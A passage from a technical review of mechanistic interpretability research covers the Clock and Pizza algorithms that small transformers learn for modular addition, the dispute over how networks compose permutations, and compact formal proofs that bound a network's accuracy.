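| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers its neighbours' to 0.40. The right answer gets the full score at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores lower at another.

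Modulo 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both (0.99 and 0.96), but a third frequency, 52, gives it a negative score. A network could in principle use one frequency and greatly amplify the small gap, but that would take large weights, which weight decay discourages.

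### What the weights and activations show

The first clue was that nearly everything in the network is periodic. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 different frequencies. A random embedding table would contain some of every frequency, but when Nanda and colleagues transformed the trained one, they found substantial amounts of only six. They also found that the later parts of the network made significant use of only five, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, one attention head's weights vary with frequency 35 as the inputs change, and one neuron's activation varies with frequency 42.

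Periodicity suggests that the network works with waves but doesn't show how it uses them, so Nanda and colleagues examined the output weights. Almost everything that affects the answer passes through the neurons, so they could multiply the last two weight matrices to get a single map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits. If the network uses the proposed algorithm, this map should contain only ten components, cos(wc) and sin(wc) at each of the five key frequencies. An approximation built from those ten leaves a residual of less than 0.55% of the map's size.

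Each component also picks out a direction in the space of neuron activations, and the algorithm says what the network should have stored there. In the direction that the output weights pair with cos(w₁₄c), it should be a multiple of cos(w₁₄(a+b)). Nanda and colleagues measured

44.6·cos(w₁₄a)cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6·sin(w₁₄a)sin(w₁₄b)

plus smaller terms. This is the right-hand side of the first identity with nearly equal coefficients and the correct minus sign. A single multiple of cos(w₁₄(a+b)) explains 93.2% of the variance in that direction, meaning the variation across all pairs of inputs. For the ten directions the figures run from 93.2% to 98.2%.

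The formula also explains 95% of the variance in the logits, about 1.44 million values across all inputs and candidate answers. It has only five adjustable numbers, one weight per key frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced the network's logits with the formula's. The loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer, so p was close to 1 in both cases.

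That improvement shows that the formula is good at modular addition, but a formula can be good at a task without describing the network. In an extreme example, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted the phases of the waves learned by networks made only of MLP layers, meaning how far each wave is shifted, and built idealised networks from them. The idealised networks reached 95.8% accuracy, although the originals reached only 0.40%. The better evidence in Nanda's case is that the formula matches the network's internal values as well as its answers.

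### Inside the attention heads and neurons

The attention heads turn out to do part of the multiplication. At the equals sign, each head pays almost no attention to the equals sign itself (0.1% to 0.4%), so it effectively divides its attention between a and b. The share that goes to a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

for a single frequency, and this explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance in each of the four heads. A head multiplies these shares by the values it reads from a and b. Those values are also cosines and sines, so the result includes products such as cos(wa)cos(wb).

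Two heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two share frequency 42, but their attention patterns are almost exact opposites. When one attends more to a, the other attends more to b by about the same amount. Since they also read nearly the same values, the products cancel and the two heads add the waves for a and b to the residual stream. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this compensates for weight decay, which keeps the embedding small.

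The MLP layer then produces the remaining products. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with a short formula containing waves of one key frequency and products of two such waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the formula explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons form groups by frequency, and the output weights connect each group to waves of its own frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group feed only into cos(w₁₄c) and sin(w₁₄c).

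### What happens when parts are removed or replaced

The network might not rely on the patterns described so far. To check, Nanda and colleagues altered it and measured the loss again. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

They first replaced the 433 well-described neurons with their formulas, which raised the loss by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10^−7 to 2.48 × 10^−7, and did not change the accuracy. In a stricter version, they kept only the parts of each neuron's activation that match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies, which cut the loss by 77%, to 5.54 × 10^−8. In the attention layer, they replaced the nonlinear function that sets each head's shares with a straight line, and the loss fell slightly, to 2.12 × 10^−7. Setting the attention heads' output to zero raised the loss to 24.3, so the heads are essential, and the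 straight line describes well how they divide their attention.

Two further tests concern the ten directions in the neuron activations that the output weights use. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, to 1.19 × 10^−7. Removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. These results add less evidence than they seem to, because the output weights consist almost entirely of the ten components and have almost nothing to use once those directions are removed.

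Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies significantly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they kept only the 40 of 12,769 wave components that belong to the key frequencies, the loss dropped by 70%, to 7.24 × 10^−8.

The same pattern held in four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each learned its own set of three or four frequencies.

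| Network | Key frequencies | Original loss | Loss without key frequencies | Loss without all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10^−7 | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10^−8 |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10^−7 | 11 | 6.2 × 10^−8 |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10^−7 | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10^−8 |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10^−7 | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10^−8 |

Changes to the logits come after the network has finished its calculation, so they show which parts of the output carry the answer but not how the network computed it. The neuron and attention replacements are therefore stronger causal evidence. The algorithm also implies a more precise test. If an experimenter gives the network 3 + 5 and rotates each of the five cosine-sine pairs in the neuron activations by its angle for 10, the answer should change from 8 to 18. Nanda and colleagues used removal and replacement instead.

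### Looking back at training

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished network. They then used it to find changes earlier in training that did not show up in ordinary measures of accuracy.

They defined two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies and a constant are kept in its logits. It measures how well the rotation algorithm would do without the rest of the network's output. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones would barely affect a network that has memorised its sums, but would greatly increase the loss of one that adds by rotation.

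With these measures, training divides into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to epoch 1,400).** The ordinary training loss and the excluded loss fall together. The network is learning its training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The ordinary losses stay flat, and from the outside nothing seems to happen. But excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, because the network is gradually coming to depend on rotation even for sums it had memorised.
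- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. The loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops, and the total size of the weights drops sharply too.

The network has therefore already built the algorithm before its sudden success. Leftover memorised answers had hidden it by interfering on unseen pairs. We wouldn't particularly expect an explanation that merely fitted the final network's outputs to reveal thousands of epochs of hidden progress, so this is good evidence that the algorithm is real. It also counts against the idea that the network found the solution by chance. When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay or any other regularisation, the network did not grok, and excluded loss didn't rise either.

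The measures are limited because calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when a network will grok.

Later studies disagree somewhat about when the algorithm appears. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* finds much of the wave structure in networks that have not yet generalised at all, and concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm "that was already there". *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes three stages, but these are memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. It studies two-layer networks without attention and proves, for a simplified version, that frequencies compete within each neuron during training. The frequency that happens to start out strongest and best aligned between the two layers wins.

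Researchers still dispute whether that fully explains why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that researchers have established which circuit a trained network runs, but have not fully explained why training on these data produces it. Only the first question matters for the impossibility claims.

### How far the result extends

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on more than 20 other networks, varying the amount of training data, the modulus, the number of layers and the kind of regularisation. They report that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalised correctly used some variation of the algorithm. But the formula fit some networks better than others. It explained 99.0% of the variance in the logits of a network trained on 70% of the pairs, but only 63.9% for one trained on 80%, which had just two key frequencies. For five two-layer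 transformers, it explained between 84.0% and 91.8%.

Others have since found the same kind of structure in networks they trained. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer that learned addition modulo 97 had 98.5% of its embedding's energy (the sum of the squared wave components) in five frequencies, one of them the constant. Networks without attention had about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) repeated the test of keeping or removing frequencies on networks that add modulo 31, and found that they also relied on a small set. But a short list of frequencies doesn't identify the algorithm, because other networks combine the same waves in a different way, known as the Pizza algorithm.

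A transformer that groks multiplication modulo a prime can look inexplicable when analysed with the wrong transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 turns multiplication into addition. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 112. The usual Fourier transform finds every frequency in such networks, which earlier researchers had taken to mean that the algorithm was different from the one for addition and harder to interpret. Ordering the numbers by exponent before applying the transform shows only a few frequencies in the embedding, and the neurons fall into groups.

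This is a reason to be careful with negative results. When asked how anyone could show that a network is *not* understandable, Nanda said it is hard to tell whether the network is uninterpretable or "it's a skill issue".

### What the account leaves unexplained

Nanda thinks the main achievement of this work was to prove that reverse engineering is possible at all, since it recovered an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. In his talk he said that "at least in some contexts, mechanistic understanding is actually possible." He has also conceded that he and his colleagues did not fully understand some details of even this small model.

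Some of these are minor. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that the rest of the network hardly uses. The formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well. The analysis also ignores a path from the attention layer to the output that bypasses the neurons. Removing that path leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the loss to between three and four times its original value, though the loss is still tiny.

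The main gap is the MLP layer. Nanda and colleagues showed which waves enter it and which products come out, and their replacements confirmed that the output depends on those products. But they did not explain how 512 ReLUs, which only turn negative numbers into zero, multiply cosines and sines. Two attention heads produce products, but only for frequencies 35 and 52, so the multiplication for the other three frequencies apparently has to happen in the neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues say that this left the MLP as a black box within the best-known example of an explained transformer, and they work out the step for networks that use Pizza.

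How much this matters depends on the standard of explanation. The 2023 account is short and understandable, and it correctly predicts the effects of many interventions, which contradicts the claim that every explanation of a trained transformer is just a plausible story. It is not yet a complete mechanistic explanation in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because that requires following every step from input to output, and one step here is known only by its inputs and outputs.

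## Different networks, different algorithms for the same task

Nanda and colleagues explained one network in detail and found variations of its algorithm, Clock, in more than 20 others. Their explanation doesn't cover every network that adds on a circle, because a small change in a network's design can lead it to use a different algorithm, with the same circles in its embedding and the same perfect accuracy.

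### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, like Nanda's network. Model A has constant attention, so its heads always weight a and b equally and can only add the two embeddings. They therefore can't help with the multiplication that Clock requires, whereas some heads in Nanda's network did.

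Model A works with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. The midpoint between 6 and 10 lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre, towards 8. All three pairs add to 4 on the clock. Every sum has its own line through the centre, and the points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm Pizza. The network adds two numbers by identifying which pair of slices contains their midpoint.

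At a frequency with angle w, the midpoint has these coordinates:

cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2) and cos(w(a−b)/2)·sin(w(a+b)/2)

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart a and b are. The network has to double the angle and treat both ends of the line alike. Absolute values can do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Subtracting the absolute value of the second coordinate from that of the first gives approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b)), and a similar calculation gives the sine. ReLUs can easily produce absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for a candidate answer c is then roughly

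|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor. The circuit in the trained network is more elaborate than this, and later researchers describe it as numerical integration.

Pizza's weakness is that the extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so Pizza cannot distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite modulo 59, but some come close, and networks compensate by using several frequencies. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 1, and Clock would give that answer a score of 1 for both sums at frequencies 1 and 2. Pizza gives it 0.62 for the first sum and 0.22 for the second at frequency 1, and 0.22 and 0.90 at frequency 2, so each frequency helps where the other is weak.

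### Tests that separate Pizza from Clock

The first test uses gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an earlier value in the network changes slightly. In Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so a small change to either one has the same effect on any logit. In Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b. Gradient symmetry is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the two embeddings.

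The second test checks whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b, as it should in Pizza but not in Clock. Its metric, distance irrelevance, compares how much these logits vary among pairs with the same difference to how much they vary overall. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter.

Zhong and colleagues also kept only a few circles in the embeddings and removed everything else. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected for the Pizza algorithm, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

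| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A's embedding contains three more circles, where the pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circles are next to each other. Using all six circles, the model gets every sum right.

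For each of the main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. Clock was the wrong formula but still explained this much because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a+b−c)). A researcher who did not know the Pizza formula might have taken 75% as decent support for Clock and attributed the rest to noise.

### From one algorithm to the other

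Zhong and colleagues then trained networks between these two designs by mixing each head's ordinary attention with constant attention. A setting α controls the mix, from 0 (all constant) to 1 (all ordinary). At low α the networks mostly learned Pizza, and above a fairly sharp threshold they mostly learned Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since an attention weight is a single number at any width. They also think some networks may be hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

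These results cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% passed the test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others also added perfectly but arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

### Are Clock and Pizza really different?

Two papers from 2025 argue that this diversity is mostly superficial. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), compares all these networks to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows it to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

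A prime such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that are neighbours on a circle. At frequency 17 modulo 59, the neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. Each neuron fires for the numbers in one stretch of its circle. The order of the numbers around the circle depends on the frequency, so neurons at different frequencies fire for different sets, and together they single out one answer.

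McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, some with constant attention, some with ordinary attention and some with none. In the first layer of all three kinds, a typical neuron's input before the ReLU was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Many networks kept perfect accuracy when the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves, although later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, in line with a theorem in the paper. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, networks tended to use frequencies that divide it.

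This is good evidence for a common template, but it does not refute Zhong and colleagues. McCracken and colleagues accept that very different Clock and Pizza circuits could compute the same features. They consider the two to be implementations of one abstract algorithm, which they compare to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures.

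Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". For each frequency, they recorded the inputs to all the neurons that use it, treated the inputs for each pair a, b as a point, and examined the shape the points form. A true Clock network should give a circle, since only a + b matters. If every neuron receives its waves for a and b with the same phase, the points fill a disc, as in Pizza. If the two phases are unrelated, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the inputs still contain separate information about a and b.

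They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' published Clock model and found a disc, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance, as in the published Pizza model. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which inputs made each neuron fire most strongly. In transformers with either kind of attention, these were usually pairs in which a and b were close together on the circle. The two kinds of transformer were only 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a statistical measure of the distance between distributions. Both were 0.17 to 0.21 away from a network that has no attention, receives the two embeddings side by side and forms a torus.

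Some of the paper's own results count against its conclusion. The theorem that allows only discs and tori assumes that neurons receive simple waves in a and b, which rules out Clock. Most first-layer neurons fit this assumption, but with ordinary attention a few also respond to waves in a + b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. They also ran Zhong and colleagues' two tests on their own networks. The two kinds of transformer overlapped, so neither test could classify every network. But on gradient symmetry the distance between them was about 0.77, which they label very strong.

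Most plausibly, transformers with ordinary attention mainly add the embeddings, as Pizza does, but also do some multiplication in the attention layer. The modulo-113 network may be such a mixture. Two of its four heads multiplied waves, while the other two only added them, which is how Pizza begins. Nanda and colleagues' measurements would still be valid either way, but "Clock" might be too simple a name for what they found.

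Nobody in this debate disputes that the circles exist. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) offers a theory of why training produces them in networks without attention. In this theory, the output weights first become evenly spaced points in a plane. The training signal then pushes the embeddings only within that plane, while weight decay shrinks everything outside it. But the theory assumes the plane, so it doesn't fully explain how the circles begin.

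### The dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task, combining two permutations. A permutation of five cards is a way of shuffling them, and there are 120. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle with the same effect as doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every shuffle a, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their shuffles. The simplest useful representation assigns a single number, +1 for shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. On their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the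 trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when c = ab. Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

Their evidence looked strong. In their main network, these two representations accounted for nearly everything in the embeddings and explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation of the product from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10^−6 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing neuron activations with the entries of the product matrix cut the loss by 70%. The evidence was weakest for the multiplication, because Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in detail how the ReLUs carried it out.

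In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the +1 and −1 case. They concluded that the neurons track cosets, such as the set of all shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1.

One of their neurons helps detect whether the combined shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some position k, and the second moves the card in some position m to position 1, so the combined shuffle takes the card from 5 to 1 exactly when k = m. The neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first shuffle for k = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second for m = 1 to 5. The total is zero if k = m and nonzero otherwise. If the total is positive, the neuron fires, and the network can rule out every answer that moves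 the card from 5 to 1. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so other neurons have to cover those cases. There are 25 pairs of start and end positions, and knowing which ones apply identifies the shuffle.

Both explanations fit the logits because they predict nearly the same scores. When a shuffle is written as a 5 × 5 matrix of zeros and ones, the matrix's trace is the number of cards that stay in place. For the shuffle abc⁻¹, this is the number of cards that ab and c move to the same positions, and the trace of the 4 × 4 version is one less. A network that only counts matching cards will therefore produce outputs that look like the result of multiplying matrices.

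Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the values from one shuffle reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, because the totals still cancel. On their account, replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should help, since neurons would then also fire for negative totals. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10^−6 to 4 × 10^−13, which they say the matrix account does not predict. They also warn that even in such a simple setting, it is very hard to be confident in the conclusions of interpretability research.

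### How far later work settled it

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons work together. A neuron that fits both descriptions must use what Wu and colleagues call a ρ-set, a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange among themselves. For the standard representation, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, one for each card.

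In the card example, their account adds two conditions. The five numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 must be the same in every neuron of the circuit, and the circuit must cover all 25 pairs of positions. When a neuron fires, it lowers the score of every answer that makes its move. The right answer makes only moves for which k = m, so no firing neuron lowers its score. For a wrong answer, the five totals that correspond to its moves add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the answer's score is lowered. If the numbers differed between neurons, the totals would not have to add up to zero, and this result would no longer be guaranteed.

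The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, the ρ-set program guaranteed at least 95%. The program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for all of them. That doesn't prove the coset account false, because the program may have relied on needlessly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the account leaves open. But Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network where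 they knew the coset account could not hold, and got results in the same direction. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, their results are only weak evidence for it.

The dispute is therefore settled for about half of the networks. In many of the others, Wu and colleagues found that one of the two conditions fails, because either the numbers differ between neurons or some pairs are missing. These networks still use cosets and representations, but nobody yet knows exactly how the networks combine the two.

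Most of the networks in this dispute have one hidden layer and no attention, so they are not transformers. Stander and colleagues and Wu and colleagues studied only networks of this kind. Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied one too, but they also trained transformers on seven groups and reported that these used the same matrix algorithm. The later corrections may apply to those transformers, but someone would have to check.

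### When two networks share an explanation

Researchers disagree over Clock and Pizza partly because they have no agreed standard for when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other.

Listing every such network is impossible, so they estimate the answer. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's. If two networks share an explanation, a variant of the first should resemble the second about as often as it resembles the first. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1. They tested this on networks built from six known programs. Networks that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks that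 used counting. The score can therefore detect partial similarity.

The definition depends on how much detail an explanation includes. Sun and Toneva argue that it must, because a definition without a fixed level of detail fails. This dependence partly resolves the argument over modular addition. Clock and Pizza can count as the same if an explanation mentions only approximate cosets, but they differ if it must also specify how the network combines a and b. In that case, the remaining question is how many real networks use each.

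This variety does little harm to an existence proof, since one explained transformer is enough even if another adds differently. But each explanation needs evidence from its own network, and that evidence must be able to rule out rival explanations. The gradient test could do this because Clock and Pizza should give different results on it, whereas removing key frequencies would damage both kinds of network.

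None of these researchers found a network they couldn't analyze at all. When an explanation failed, closer study usually produced a better one or at least identified the condition that didn't hold. But Zhong and colleagues' non-circular transformers and about half of Wu and colleagues' networks still lack a full explanation, even though mathematicians completely understand the tasks they perform.

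## Formal proofs as a test of how much is explained

Wu and colleagues took their method of turning explanations into proofs from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is, without understanding it, by running it on every possible input. The 2024 paper's idea is that someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less work.

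### What the proofs consist of

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights. The argument shows that, for any network of the same design, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how many arithmetic operations the program performs, since the argument is short by comparison.

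A good explanation lets the programmer skip calculations. For example, if a network hardly uses the order of its inputs, the program doesn't have to check every order separately. But the guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program must also calculate the most that the order could matter and assume that it always does that much harm.

Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation. The result of an ordinary ablation can depend on which values the experimenter puts in, as it did in the InterpBench models. A pessimal ablation uses whatever values would hurt the network most, so a good result can't come from a lucky choice. A wrong explanation then leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. In the worst case, the proof shows only that the network is at least 0% accurate, a bound researchers call vacuous because it is true of any network.

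The method also measures simplicity, which ablation doesn't. An explanation as complicated as the network could pass every ablation test, but it wouldn't shorten the proof. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any step-by-step causal account on both accuracy and simplicity.

### Transformers that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on transformers that output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and training used fewer than 2.5% of them. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right.

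The attention head attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. On the input 20, 7, 23, 22, the number 23 would get about 76% of the attention, 22 about 22%, 20 about 2% and 7 practically none. The head raises the logit of each number accordingly, so 23 gets the highest logit.

Everything else in the network matters little. When Gross and colleagues removed the influence of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number in the input also slightly affects the output without going through the head. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of inputs.

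### How much accuracy the shorter proofs guarantee

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees, and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives averages for four of the strategies.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | the separate paths through the network | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
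| Sub-cubic | also, that larger numbers get more attention | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic with a shortcut for attention | also, that one simple pattern dominates the attention scores | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that an attention head only takes weighted averages. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original input. The simpler inputs keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other. For 20, 7, 23, 22, they include 20, 20, 23, 22 and 7, 7, 23, 22. The program therefore checks at most 64³ combinations of three numbers, using the worst order for each. It also calculates the effect of each path through the network once and stores it in a table, rather than running the whole network each time. The proof takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion.

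To go below 64³, the program can't check each possible third number separately. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes that the head copies the most harmful of them. This works well if the head hardly attends to any number in the group, but not for numbers close to the largest. A number 1 below the largest still gets about a third as much attention. In the worst case, it could raise a wrong answer's logit by about 13, while the right answer's usual lead is only about 7. A number 3 below could raise it by about 1. Many inputs with two close numbers therefore count as failures in the proof, although the network nearly always gets them right.

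The bound also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. A program that finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately may combine a case where the largest number is 5 with one where it is 60, which is impossible because the input has only one largest number. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy, even though it relies on the same explanation.

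Better explanations lead to better guarantees when the proof method stays the same. One group of proofs assumes that a single pattern accounts for the attention scores, and its guarantees were better for networks in which that pattern was more dominant. For one method, the strength of the pattern explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Across all the methods, however, proofs that used more of the explanation gave lower guarantees. Gross and colleagues compare this to lossy compression, since a shorter description usually leaves something out.

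These proofs are most useful when there are too many inputs to test. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### Counting what is left unexplained

The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. If a proof treats part of the network as a black box, every value that part returns for each possible input counts. For example, a black box that takes one of 64 numbers and returns two values adds 128.

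Brute force treats the whole network as a black box with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ inputs, which leaves 2^30, or about a billion, unexplained dimensions. The cubic proof replaces this with five tables that describe the separate paths through the network. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or roughly 2^14. Knowing how the network is divided into paths therefore removes nearly all of the unexplained dimensions, while knowing that it attends to larger numbers removes only about half of the rest.

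One of the remaining tables describes the copying. Gross and colleagues understood what this part does but not how a 32-dimensional residual stream copies 64 different numbers, and they couldn't find a way to check it that takes little computation.

Wu and colleagues had more success with a more detailed explanation. Their program builds an idealised copy of each network that follows the explanation exactly. This copy is so symmetrical that a single run gives the right answer's margin over the other answers for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The program then calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the difference is smaller than that margin, the real network must be right too. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For the 55 networks in which Wu and colleagues found no departure from the explanation, the guaranteed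 accuracy averaged 91.7%.

### Why small errors add up

The guarantee in the last row of the table is much weaker than the one in the row above because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. These are small leftovers in the weights that look like noise. They do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine.

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one simple pattern (larger numbers get higher scores) accounts for nearly all of the result. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the part they couldn't explain changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7, so the actual error is harmless.

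But a short proof has to avoid multiplying out the matrices. If the program examines the leftover in each matrix separately, it can only multiply the four worst cases together. One standard measure of a matrix's size then gives a bound of about 43, and another that takes less computation gives 2,732. A leftover that large would be equivalent to raising a number by nearly 400, when the numbers only go up to 63. Gross and colleagues found a better method that gives a bound of 5.7 but still requires some matrix multiplication. Without that multiplication, the bound is 97.

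The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which tries to extend these proofs to language models, sets out how the error grows:

ε(l) ≤ K(l)·ε(l−1) + e(l)

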